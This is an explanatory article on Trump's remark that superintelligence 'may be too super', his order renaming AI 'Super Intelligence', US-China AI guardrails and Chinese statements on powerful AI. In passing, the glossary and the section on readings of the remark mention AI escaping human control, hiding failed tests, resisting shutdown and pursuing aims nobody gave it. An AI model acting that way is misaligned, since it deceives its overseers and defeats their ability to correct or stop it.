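# Trump's remark that superintelligence "may be too super", and what China is saying about superintelligence

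## The remark, the post about it and the terms they use

In the autumn of 2026, US President Donald Trump said superintelligence "may be too super". People who work on artificial intelligence use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. But Trump has ordered US agencies to write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence of every kind, so the remark alone doesn't show which meaning he intended. That season, he met President Xi Jinping of China twice, with AI on the agenda, while officials, Party writers and company leaders in China were also making statements about very powerful AI.

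The remark is best known as the title of a blog post. Jacques Thibodeau, writing on the web forum LessWrong as jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, put the quotation in his title on 21 November and followed it with the question "What is China saying?" Trump had used these words, or something very close to them, at least five weeks earlier. On 15 October the Russian state broadcaster RT reported his call to keep AI from becoming "too super", in *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026). He may have used the words more than once, but a reader could easily take Thibodeau's title for a quotation from 20 November, because his summary opens with a press conference that Trump gave at the White House that day.

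LessWrong is a public discussion site that grew out of a group blog on human reasoning, and a large share of its posts now concern the dangers of advanced AI. Many people who work on those dangers professionally read it or write for it. Readers vote posts up or down, and the total appears beside the title. Thibodeau's post drew a modest 39 points and one comment, while *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026), a personal essay on cultural differences that might hinder AI safety outreach there, drew 202 points and 26 comments.

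The post is a follow-up to Thibodeau's earlier "The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China", and most of it is about China. It starts with the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, after which Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. The leaders have not publicly defined "guardrails", which here means limits or safety rules of some kind. Thibodeau then discusses an article in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, on the danger that AI could threaten human survival, and collects reactions to it, some of them Chinese. He also quotes the heads of Chinese AI laboratories on building AI that improves itself. His impression is that the companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

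Trump's remark leads to a question about China because of an argument that the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes in *How China Thinks About AI*, and which he often hears when he talks to people about AI safety. The argument is that America must slow down before someone there builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. This conclusion depends on the claim that China won't slow down. Thompson complains that people in the industry defend that claim to him just after telling him that they are no experts on China, and he spent two weeks putting the question to a dozen people who are. Thibodeau's collection of Chinese statements is also relevant to the claim, as is the work of the LessWrong writers whom alkjash praised in October for bringing AI safety ideas to Chinese readers, in the hope of an eventual international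 pause.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. An AGI could keep a company's books one month, prepare its lawsuits the next and then plan experiments for its chemists, learning each job about as readily as a capable new employee. A chess program that beats every human isn't AGI, because it can only play chess. People disagree about how much of this work a system must be able to do and how reliably, so a claim that AGI has or hasn't arrived means little until the speaker explains which jobs count.

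Superintelligence, or ASI (artificial superintelligence), is a much higher bar. A superintelligent system would be far better than the best humans in nearly every field, such as mathematics, engineering, military planning and negotiation. A system that was that good at mathematics but mediocre at everything else would not qualify. Superintelligence in this sense may not exist yet. Trump's phrase "super intelligence", written with a space, is his label for all artificial intelligence, including systems that are far from superintelligent. Under his order, a federal document that once described the spam filter on a government mail server as artificial intelligence should now describe it as "super intelligence".

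Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. For example, a model might devise a more efficient way to train models. Developers then use that method to train a successor, which is a better researcher and finds a further improvement that the first model would have missed. A program that gets stronger at the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself isn't RSI, because it gets better at playing Go but not at designing Go programs. Engineers' use of AI tools to write code is an intermediate case. The tools speed up AI research, but people still choose the experiments and judge the results. This becomes RSI only to the extent that AI takes over those jobs too.

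An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in AI ability driven by recursive self-improvement, though recursive self-improvement doesn't guarantee one. In the simplest model, ability *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* raised to the power *r*, where *r* measures how much a better researcher helps after allowing for the remaining problems getting harder. If *r* is above 1, growth keeps accelerating and *A* would become infinite at a finite date, except that chips, electricity or something else would run short first. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and AI can keep improving itself for years without an explosion. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI could advance is about the size of *r* and how soon physical limits would slow growth.

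Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims that the people responsible for them intend. Training a coding model to admit that its program failed a test, even when nobody would have noticed, is alignment work. Training the same model to write better programs is not, because a more capable model can have the same bad aims as before. Putting a password on its server isn't alignment either, though it may well be sensible. The two leaders' "guardrails" could in principle involve alignment, or they could restrict what people do with AI, for example by requiring a human to approve a military strike.

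An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The clearest example would be an AI system that killed everyone while pursuing its own goals. A regime that used AI to permanently oppress the whole world would also count. A cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a month would not, however many people died, because the survivors could rebuild. The distinction matters when reading official statements because governments often warn about AI-assisted crime and lost jobs, while official publications much more rarely warn about the survival of the species.

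Someone who is "AGI-pilled" is convinced that AGI is coming and should guide decisions now, and "ASI-pilled" means the same for superintelligence. Thompson recounts that several AI experts insisted for a long time that China was not AGI-pilled. jacquesthibs thinks Chinese AI companies are becoming AGI-pilled, or already are, but are not ASI-pilled. Such a company would plan its spending around machines that can do any office job, and would treat talk of machines far beyond human ability as speculation. It might worry a good deal about unemployment and misuse, and much less about losing control of AI.

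### AI in late 2026

By early December, AI had become a direct concern for state security. In his weekly survey of 3 December, *AI #197*, Zvi (2026) pointed to a joint statement by three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had issued their own statement, and they and the government were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. Zvi called the matter "kind of a big deal" and put off a full account until the situation was clearer, but he warned readers that AI would crack things in ways they had not considered. Governments and banks depend on encryption to protect their secrets, so a head of government has reason to take an interest in machines that might break it, even without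 a view on superintelligence.

Those announcements came after Trump's remark, so they can't explain it. But the argument over whether AI was moving too fast was already public in September. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed, according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026), a report on the trade site ChinaTechNews. Trump responded a day after Amodei spoke. He said some regulation might be necessary, but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen" and told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". By then AI was also an election issue in the US, because voters in both parties had begun to object to the very large data centers that companies were building in small towns.

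### Events from September to early December 2026

- 12–13 September: On a weekend trip to Ireland, Trump plays down calls for curbs on AI.
- 19 September: Trump proposes a new name for AI, which the Russian state news agency translates as "higher intelligence" in РИА Новости's *Трамп предложил переименовать ИИ в "высший интеллект"* (2026).
- 24 September, before the White House summit: Trump writes that "Super Intelligence (SI)" will be a big topic with Xi, but that he wants to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China does too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).
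- 24 September, at the summit: Xi urges safeguards on AI, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).
- 26 September: The White House announces a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that is to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports.
- 26 September: China's foreign ministry responds to the new American term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).
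- 29 September: Trump signs an executive order on the term, and leading AI companies sign a voluntary safety commitment, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).
- 8 October: Trump posts that the White House considers anyone who still uses the term "artificial intelligence" an enemy, as Рыбин (2026), in *Трамп объявил врагом любого, кто не называет ИИ "сверхинтеллектом"*, reports in a Russian government newspaper.
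- 15 October: RT reports Trump's call to keep AI from becoming "too super".
- 16 November: *Qiushi* publishes its article on the danger of an intelligence explosion.
- 19 November: Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia meet in Shenzhen, the first time the leaders of the three countries have sat down together, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Trump, Xi and Putin's historic summit* (2026).
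- 20 November: Trump discusses the trip at a White House press conference and offers few concrete results, as Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, reports.
- 21 November: Thibodeau publishes his post on LessWrong.
- 29 November: Trump announces that the term "super intelligence" will be mandatory in the United States, according to РИА Новости's *Трамп назвал термин "сверхинтеллект" обязательным к использованию в США* (2026).
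- 3 December: Zvi reports the joint statements on cryptography by US government bodies and eight technology companies.

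## How "super intelligence" became the US government's name for AI

Trump's new name for AI went from a suggestion to an instruction for the whole executive branch in ten days. On 19 September he suggested changing the name and polled his social media followers about it. On 22 September he announced the new name to the United Nations General Assembly, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globality scheme" to control artificial intelligence, "hereinafter called super intelligence". He objected that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake" when it is not. Tangermann (2026), in *Trump Furious That Nobody Is Calling AI by His Dingbat New Name*, mocks the effort but quotes these passages directly.

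On 29 September, after a White House summit with technology executives, Trump signed an executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", and the executives signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Within a week, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 8 October, Trump called users of the old term "THE ENEMY!" and described the new one as "highly accepted", although the order was only nine days old.

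### The order and whom it binds

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14434, requires that, as far as the law permits, "the executive branch shall use the terms 'Super Intelligence' and 'SI'" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" (quoted in Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory*, 2026). The requirement covers official letters, public communications, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that aren't statutes. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) includes longer extracts from the order.

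The order binds only executive departments and agencies, so Congress, state governments, companies and newspapers can still write "AI". Within the agencies, it applies only to new documents, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Existing contracts, grants, regulations and statutes keep their wording. For example, if the Department of Energy signed a grant for AI research in August, that grant would still say "AI", but a press release about the next round of grants should say "SI". If the release quoted an act of Congress on artificial intelligence, the quotation would keep the old term, because a president can't rewrite a statute by order.

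The order uses the existing legal definition of AI. It defines "Super Intelligence" as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, which comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. That section includes any machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Wiley concludes that the order changes federal terminology but not which technologies federal law covers.

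The order sets no threshold of ability, so it gives the most and least capable systems the same name. This fits badly with the White House's reasons in the same document, which support a separate name for the most capable systems. The White House writes that American technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term came into use, and that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate pieces of human intelligence.

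A different definition may be on its way. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. He has to submit proposed legislation that defines "super intelligence" and addresses the places where existing statutes refer to AI, according to Dickey (2026) in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals. Counting from 29 September, his deadline was 28 November, but it's unclear whether he met it. He doesn't have to publish the draft, so the White House could already have one. On 6 December, Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the order's meaning.

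A draft wouldn't change the law unless Congress passed it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, has guaranteed that from next year Congress won't call artificial intelligence "SI", and his party is about to take control of both houses. He made an exception for a frontier language model that is "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super ...". That would bring the official name back close to the technical meaning, though Lieu kept Trump's spelling. The borrowed definition will probably last for a good while.

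### The claim about the Securities and Exchange Commission

In late November Trump suggested that the name would become compulsory outside the government as well. On 28 November, Trump (2026) complained on Truth Social that Fox News and The Wall Street Journal "never use" the new name, but predicted that it would win out anyway because "It's SUPER, not Artificial!" He then wrote that someone should explain the right term to Shannon Bream, a Fox News host who had been saying "artificial" on her programme, and that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory". The next day РИА Новости went further than the post, reporting in its headline that Trump had called the term mandatory in the United States.

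The SEC regulates the stock and bond markets, so it has little or no say over the words a television host uses. Broadcasters answer to the Federal Communications Commission, which can't dictate constitutionally protected speech either. EconoTimes' *Trump Presses ‘Super Intelligence’ Term After Fox Host Uses ‘AI’* (2026) reports that The Independent called Trump's suggestion questionable for this reason. Inquisitr, a site that produces its stories with AI tools, cites The Hill as saying that the SEC could propose a rule or require the term in its own documents. A rule would need a period of public comment and might end up in court, and the September order probably already requires the term in SEC documents.

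A third possibility, which would matter more to companies, is that the SEC makes them replace "AI" with "SI". 东方财富网's *特朗普称美国证券交易委员会拟强制使用“SI”取代“AI”* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, summarises a Bloomberg report that the SEC has several ways to press listed companies to do this. Under existing law it can define terms and warn companies that similar wording might mislead investors. But using those powers to require "SI" would undermine investor protection. A company with software that sorts invoices misleads nobody by writing in its annual report that it uses artificial intelligence, but if it writes "super intelligence", an investor who knows the technical term may think it has made the most valuable invention in history.

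The SEC has used the term itself. *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that Atkins was already speaking of the rise of "super intelligence" by 10 November. *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that on 3 December the SEC published a statement by Hohl, its chief accountant, on the responsible use of super intelligence in financial reporting. The statement's subtitle, "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", doesn't suggest that the SEC was starting a campaign to change the vocabulary.

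### The dispute over the name

Trump has a point that "artificial" can mean fake, as in artificial fur, but it can also mean real and made by people, as in artificial light. The researchers who introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s presumably meant it in the second sense, since they hoped to build machines that could really do things that take intelligence in people. Trump's complaint is about what the word suggests, and he was still making it on 4 December, when he said "It's not artificial, it's super" and added that it might sometimes be "too super".

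The main objection is to the replacement term, which already meant something else. Croxton (2026), *'Super Intelligence'*, published by the defence news site Defense One on the day of the UN speech, described the plan as an attempt to rebrand AI "with an existing term of art". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book titled *Superintelligence* in 2014. Someone who dislikes the word "artificial" could have picked a name that wasn't already in use for something else, such as "machine intelligence".

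Guy Zidkia, the chief executive of mylo AI, defends the new name to Giella by saying that the industry is moving from specialised programs towards versatile systems, and that adopting the term "acknowledges the direction" of that change. This would be a fair defence of a name for where the technology is going, but Trump's order applies the name to everything that exists now, including the specialised programs that Zidkia thinks the industry is leaving behind. A better defence is that governments often define words for their own purposes, and a lawyer can look up "SI" in the order to find out precisely what it covers. The definition doesn't help most people who read a press release, because they never look up the order.

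Conservative media have mostly kept saying "AI", which provoked the November posts. Trump's "never" was a slight exaggeration, at least for the wider Fox business, because Compton's report for Fox Business used "SI accord" in its headline. The public and the AI industry still broadly say "AI". Trump has had similar trouble with other names. His orders on the "Gulf of America" and "Lake America" haven't changed what most people call those waters, and the "Department of War" remains a secondary title because Congress would have to approve an official change.

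Company leaders have gone along with the name when doing so committed them to little. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the nonbinding "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Tangermann, who adds that Elon Musk uses the term too. In the accord, the name covers all AI, but the companies haven't given up the older meaning. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon and wrote of systems "1000x smarter and more capable than humans", which he thinks will be hard for humanity to control.

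The day after Trump's order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Dickey thinks the practical difficulty for organisations is using two vocabularies that only sometimes refer to the same systems. A software supplier might fill in a federal form about its "SI" and a Californian one about its "AI", and would have to check that both forms refer to the same product. Wiley also warns that federal language could drift away from international industry standards.

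Federal agencies have mostly complied, in Giella's judgement, though not consistently. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its initiative to strengthen the global AI supply chain, "the Department of State's flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the same web page. The Department of Energy announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, posted a notice that it was working to add the new term to its communications. On the White House web page that carries the order, the menu still lists "Lead the World in AI" among the administration's priorities and links to a site called AI.Gov.

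### Three systems and two meanings

The order's label and the technical term give different answers for most systems.

| System | "Super intelligence" under the order? | Superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | Yes | No |
| A current frontier model | Yes | Probably not |
| A system better than every human at research | Yes, with one possible exception | Only if it is also far ahead in nearly every other field |

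A spam filter meets the statutory definition, though it is nowhere near superintelligence. People define its objective, which is to keep junk out of the inbox. It predicts whether each message is junk and decides where to put it, which changes what the user sees. The statute also describes systems that build models from what they perceive, so a filter that learned from millions of examples fits the definition more clearly than a hand-typed list of banned words.

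A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day, also counts under the order because it can recommend or make a change when a programmer asks it to find a bug. It is harder to say whether such a model is a superintelligence. Current models outperform nearly everyone on some tasks, but that isn't enough, and Wang still writes about superintelligence as something in the future. People could reasonably disagree about how close current models are, but the order's label doesn't depend on the answer, since it would also apply to far less capable models.

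The research system could plan better experiments than any scientist and find proofs that no mathematician can, but negotiate badly and have no military judgement. It wouldn't be a superintelligence in the strict sense, but it might soon become one, because it could use its research skills to improve AI. People who worry about an intelligence explosion have this kind of machine in mind, and under the order it has the same label as the spam filter.

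The order's definition might even miss such a system at its most dangerous. The statute refers to "human-defined objectives", so if the system came to pursue aims that no human had given it, a literal reader could say it was no longer "super intelligence". A court would more likely decide that the definition applied because the developers had trained the system towards objectives of their own. Still, Congress plainly wrote the definition for tools that do what people ask of them.

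The confusion is easiest to see in diplomatic language. Kratsios spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Wiley's summary, which uses the new term, he said that advances in SI bring significant opportunities for growth and science, and that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. This is a familiar American position if SI means AI. But a delegate who had missed the General Assembly speech the day before could have thought SI meant superintelligence, and understood the United States to be saying that machines far beyond human ability are on their way, that this is good for the economy, and that there should be no new international body to deal with them.

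The same day in Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on "superintelligence", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that the ban would be permanent and that a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry. A federal agency commenting on the bill in the approved language would have to refer to both a department for "super intelligence" and a ban on "superintelligence". Because the two terms differ only by a space, someone who heard the comment on the radio could conclude that the sponsors wanted to ban all AI.

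Trump's version of the name is two capitalised words, while the industry usually writes one. The two sound the same, and people often drop the space in writing too. Giella's headline has "superintelligence rebrand", and the summary above Dickey's article gives "superintelligence" as the term that agencies must use. By October, a Russian government newspaper was translating the label as *сверхинтеллект*, a word that Russian writers also use for superintelligence. A simple check for federal documents is to put "AI" back in and see whether the sentence still makes sense. The Energy Department's awards to advance AI for science pass this check easily. It is much less help with Trump's own remarks, because he uses the name as both a label and a description.

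### Whether Xi accepted the name

The White House has also stated that Xi accepted the new term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American switch, CNA reported. If Xi did accept it, the two governments would agree on a word for what they are discussing and on the name of their "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

A foreign government can respect a change of name without adopting it. For example, it can respect the American decision to write "Gulf of America" and still print "Gulf of Mexico" on its maps. Both accounts may be honest. Xi may have said something polite about the term, or simply not objected when Trump used it, and American officials may have taken this for agreement. But the ministry's wording is the better evidence of Chinese policy, because China chose it to state its own position in public, while the White House was describing another government's position.

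A Chinese news report from two months later also suggests that nothing changed. On 29 November, 东方财富网 used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, 人工智能, in its own voice, and put 超级智能, literally "super intelligence", in quotation marks as the name that Trump was promoting. This is only one item, from a financial news site that doesn't speak for the government. Still, Chinese media tend to follow their leaders' terminology closely, and if Xi had adopted a new name for one of his government's main priorities, it would be odd for a site like this to treat it as a peculiarly American term.

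Adopting Trump's label would also cause more trouble in Chinese than in English. 超级智能 is already a standard Chinese word for superintelligence, and Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so spelling can't distinguish the label from the technical term. The same news item gives Trump's phrase in English as "superintelligence", in one word. If Chinese officials adopted the label, they would use the same word in warnings about machines far beyond human ability and in plans for better factory software. For now, a Chinese text that uses 超级智能 without mentioning Trump is probably about superintelligence.

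## What "too super" could mean

The fullest version of the remark found so far is in a Russian-language RT report of 15 October. It quotes Trump as saying that AI isn't artificial but "super", and that it can sometimes become "too super", which is what "we need to keep an eye on". These quotes are translated back into English from Russian, so his own words were probably slightly different. He said nearly the same thing on 4 December, again calling AI "too super" just after denying that it is artificial.

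### When and where he said it

RT posted its report at 10:29 a.m. Moscow time, 3:29 a.m. in Washington, so Trump had almost certainly spoken by the end of 14 October. RT doesn't give the occasion or any question he was answering, but he was promoting the new name at the time. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), a mid-month opinion piece, says he had doubled down on the renaming order "in recent days". RT also mentions his "enemy" post right after the quotation.

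RT's headline, in which Trump calls on people not to let AI become "too super", is stronger than the quotation beneath it. The headline suggests a limit, but in the quotation he says only that this needs watching, and governments watch many things they don't plan to limit, such as the stock market. RT's translator also seems to have heard a pun. RT uses *сверхинтеллект* for the executive order but switches to *суперинтеллект* for Trump's own words, which preserves the pun because *сверх* can't stand alone as an adjective in Russian.

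The November date comes from Thibodeau, whose title includes the English words "It may be too super" but whose summary doesn't identify the event where Trump said them. The obvious candidate is the press conference of 20 November, his first since the midterm elections. CBS News' *Watch Live* (2026) has running notes that show AI came up. His staff apparently didn't consider it the main subject, because the headline of the White House's *At Press Briefing, President Trump Touts Historic Wins for Americans* (2026) mentions health care but not AI.

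He could also have said it in China. *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* (Ordoñez, 2026), an earlier version of the NPR report, notes that Trump did not formally take questions there, though presidents usually do on foreign trips. But he gave Fox News a live interview from Shenzhen on the evening of 18 November, Washington time, and the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) lists "Super Intelligence" among the topics. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that the next day Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, without explaining what the word meant. Alternatively, Thibodeau may have been quoting the October remark five weeks later.

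No transcript has turned up that settles whether Trump made two remarks or three, or what question prompted the November one. "It may be too super" would be alarming as an answer to "Could this kill everyone?" but close to a boast as an answer to "Do you still like the new name?" The best available evidence of what he meant is what he said and did before and after.

### Four readings

Trump may simply have been joking about his own label. He had named the technology "super", so "too super" was an obvious joke, and it wouldn't mean that he planned to limit the technology. If this is right, we would expect him to make the remark when he is talking about the name, repeat it in much the same words, and not change AI policy afterwards.

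Or he may want AI to stay below a certain level of ability. The word "too" implies that such a level exists. If he wanted a limit, he would eventually have to say where it is or ask someone to work it out. He might back a cap on the computing power used to train one model, or require a company to get a license before it lets AI run its own research. At the very least, he would stop promising that there will be no brakes.

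Worrying about losing control of AI is different from wanting a ceiling on its capability. A person can want a ceiling only because of unemployment, and someone who fears that AI will disobey its owners may prefer to fund alignment research and let capability rise. If Trump were worried about losing control, he would probably talk about systems that ignore instructions or resist a shutdown, and he would find it awkward to call warnings of extinction a hoax.

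Trump could also have been trying to reassure voters or Xi. The midterm elections were less than three weeks away when RT published its report, and many voters were uneasy about AI. Xi had urged safeguards in September. A politician risks very little by sounding vaguely cautious. If reassurance was the aim, Trump would sound careful in front of worried people and bolder in front of others, and would do little that binds American companies. If Xi was the audience, Trump should sound cautious mostly around their meetings.

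More than one of these can be true, since politicians often joke in order to reassure people.

### What he had said about the danger before

In a 2024 podcast interview, while out of office, Trump called AI alarming and mentioned "those people that say it takes over the human race". He was repeating other people's view rather than agreeing with it, and he was at least as interested in advancing the technology. Still, this is the best evidence for reading "too super" as a worry about control, because it shows that he had heard the argument and didn't mock it.

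By July 2025 Trump was mostly enthusiastic. "It's not artificial, it's genius", he told an AI summit in Washington, and The Spectator's *Trump gives the government to the machines* put the line under its headline. PC Gamer covered his wish to change the name and his dislike of "anything artificial", and its writer joked that the arrival of "superintelligence" "might be more up his street". His complaint about the word "artificial" and the form of his sentence are therefore both more than a year older than the executive order. Only the last word has changed, and "genius" doesn't suggest the worry about excess that "too super" does.

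In August 2026 Trump called AI "the biggest thing" and "mostly good", according to Grabien's *Trump*, a transcript from an archive of broadcast clips. "Mostly" is a concession of sorts, but he then turned immediately to communities that object to data centers, and said a lot of people think China is behind the objections, because America is winning.

On 21 September Trump dismissed the extinction warnings in a Truth Social post, which Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that the people who now say "AI is going to kill us" are the ones who said global warming would kill everyone in twelve years, and he called the warnings "more of a Hoax" than the Russia affair. His argument is about the people giving the warnings, and it fits badly with the most prominent of them that month, the heads of AI companies, who stood to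 lose money from a slowdown.

In the same post, Trump wrote "We will be careful" and said the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to", but that he would "only encourage" the technology. The October remark also follows a good deal of enthusiasm with a short clause about vigilance. He had already promised vigilance in the post that made the hoax charge, so his later comment about keeping an eye on AI should not be read as a change of mind.

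Law enforcement is also a strange tool for someone who wants a ceiling on AI capability or fears losing control. Prosecutors can charge a gang that uses AI to rob a bank, but they can't charge a company for training a model that is too capable unless Congress first makes that a crime. And an indictment wouldn't stop an AI system that had escaped its owners' control.

Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN the next day. Two days after that, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". He almost certainly meant that he wanted to leave the rules alone, since Political Wire sets the sentence beside a Bloomberg report that he expected no moves towards guardrails at the summit. Taken literally, the sentence would mean a freeze, which would be the strictest ceiling of all.

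On 26 September, Trump told reporters outside the White House that the US "is not going to be putting on brakes". According to the Al Jazeera report *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said that people who want brakes are trying to "stop our progress" because America is so far ahead of China. These remarks are hard to reconcile with a limit on AI capability, because such a limit would require the US to brake once AI reached a certain level. He also said that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI, since a country in the lead doesn't open its work to others.

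In private, his government was more accommodating. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. On the day he told reporters he would rather not integrate, news broke that he and Xi had agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). If Trump wanted his public words to reassure Xi, he chose them badly that week. He sounded less cautious in public than his government was in the talks, which is the reverse of what that version of the reassurance reading predicts.

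### The lunch with AI executives

Trump hosted the heads of several AI companies for lunch on 29 September, then spoke to reporters alongside some of the executives for about 32 minutes. The transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026) opens with a question about who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. "It's not AI, it's SI", Trump replied. When the reporter tried again, Trump said the name had officially changed that day.

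Another reporter suggested this was about more than a name. Trump said "Yes, go ahead", more likely to call on the next questioner than to concede the point. Shortly afterwards someone asked what his intelligence people tell him a bad actor could do with the technology. Trump answered that a *good* actor could do tremendous things in medicine, and that researchers were already finding solutions they had never thought possible.

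These exchanges make the missing November question somewhat less important. Trump had answered two consecutive questions about hacking by talking about the name. So even if a transcript turned up showing that a reporter asked about human extinction just before he said "It may be too super," his words would be only weak evidence that he was thinking about extinction.

If Trump wanted a ceiling, the lunch was also a good opportunity to ask for one. Amodei, who had called for a slowdown earlier that month, was there and spoke to the press for 36 seconds. When a reporter asked whether the companies' accord was binding in any way, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding, yeah". A moral obligation may influence executives who gave their word in public, but the government can't enforce it if one of them changes his mind.

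### What he did after the remark

The strongest evidence that Trump meant something serious is his agreement with Xi. In September he expected no guardrails, and by 20 November he was announcing joint ones. But the guardrails are still undefined. The only concrete item in Thibodeau's summary is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that Trump and Xi agreed humans should stay involved in military decisions. Such a rule would keep a person in charge of a strike, but it would not limit how capable AI systems could become.

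His other actions mostly favor more AI, at least in America. The US tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance reports. Export limits hold back only a rival's capability, so a government in a race would want them whether or not it was worried about superintelligence. At the press conference, Trump said he wanted to heavily tax American companies that had built data centers overseas. The tax might bring data centers home, but it wouldn't obviously reduce their number. CBS News still described him that day as "staunchly opposed" to domestic restrictions on AI.

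He kept promoting the name into December. He spent a lot of his public effort that autumn on what to call AI, which would be surprising if he was alarmed by how capable it was becoming.

### What supporters and critics make of him

The White House presents Trump's position as confidence. In its release on the Fox interview, it says he "delivered a message of American resurgence", and the page's menu lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's top priorities. In his own posts, Trump says he expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet, thinks whoever wins at AI wins overall, and trusts existing law enforcement to deal with trouble. A supporter can say that "too super" fits this position, as the comment of a man who likes the technology and is watching it.

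This argument has some merit. Fraud and hacking are already crimes, and a president can have them prosecuted without a theory of superintelligence. Trump may also reasonably think that a country that slows down alone will lose its lead. The argument is weakest for irreversible harms, because law enforcement usually acts after the harm is done. "Rein things in if we have to" works only if someone notices the problem in time and can still act.

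Critics say that he doesn't understand what he is encouraging. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece from 23 September, accuses him of wanting unrestricted development and of calling critics of AI "sick". It says he "has not even begun to understand the global risks" and attributes this to a nationalistic myth of a race to completion. Raw Story, which is nearly as hostile, cites NASA against his climate claims and points out that he disagrees with the majority of Americans who oppose data centers near them, and with the technology executives who want their industry regulated.

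These critics have been largely right about domestic policy so far. Both pieces came out before the "too super" remark, and Trump has done nothing since to limit American AI development. They would have had more trouble predicting the joint guardrails. Their claim that he doesn't understand the risks is also hard to prove from speeches. A president who understood the risks might still call them a hoax six weeks before an election, and while Trump was doing so, his own officials were discussing guardrails with China.

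### Which readings survive

The reading that Trump was playing on his own label fits the evidence well. He said the words in October and again in December while insisting that AI isn't artificial. He had been using the first half of the line since 2025, when the compliment was "genius", and could only make the joke once he had settled on "super". If this reading is right, we would also expect policy to stay the same. It has in the United States, but it's unclear whether that holds for the guardrails with Xi.

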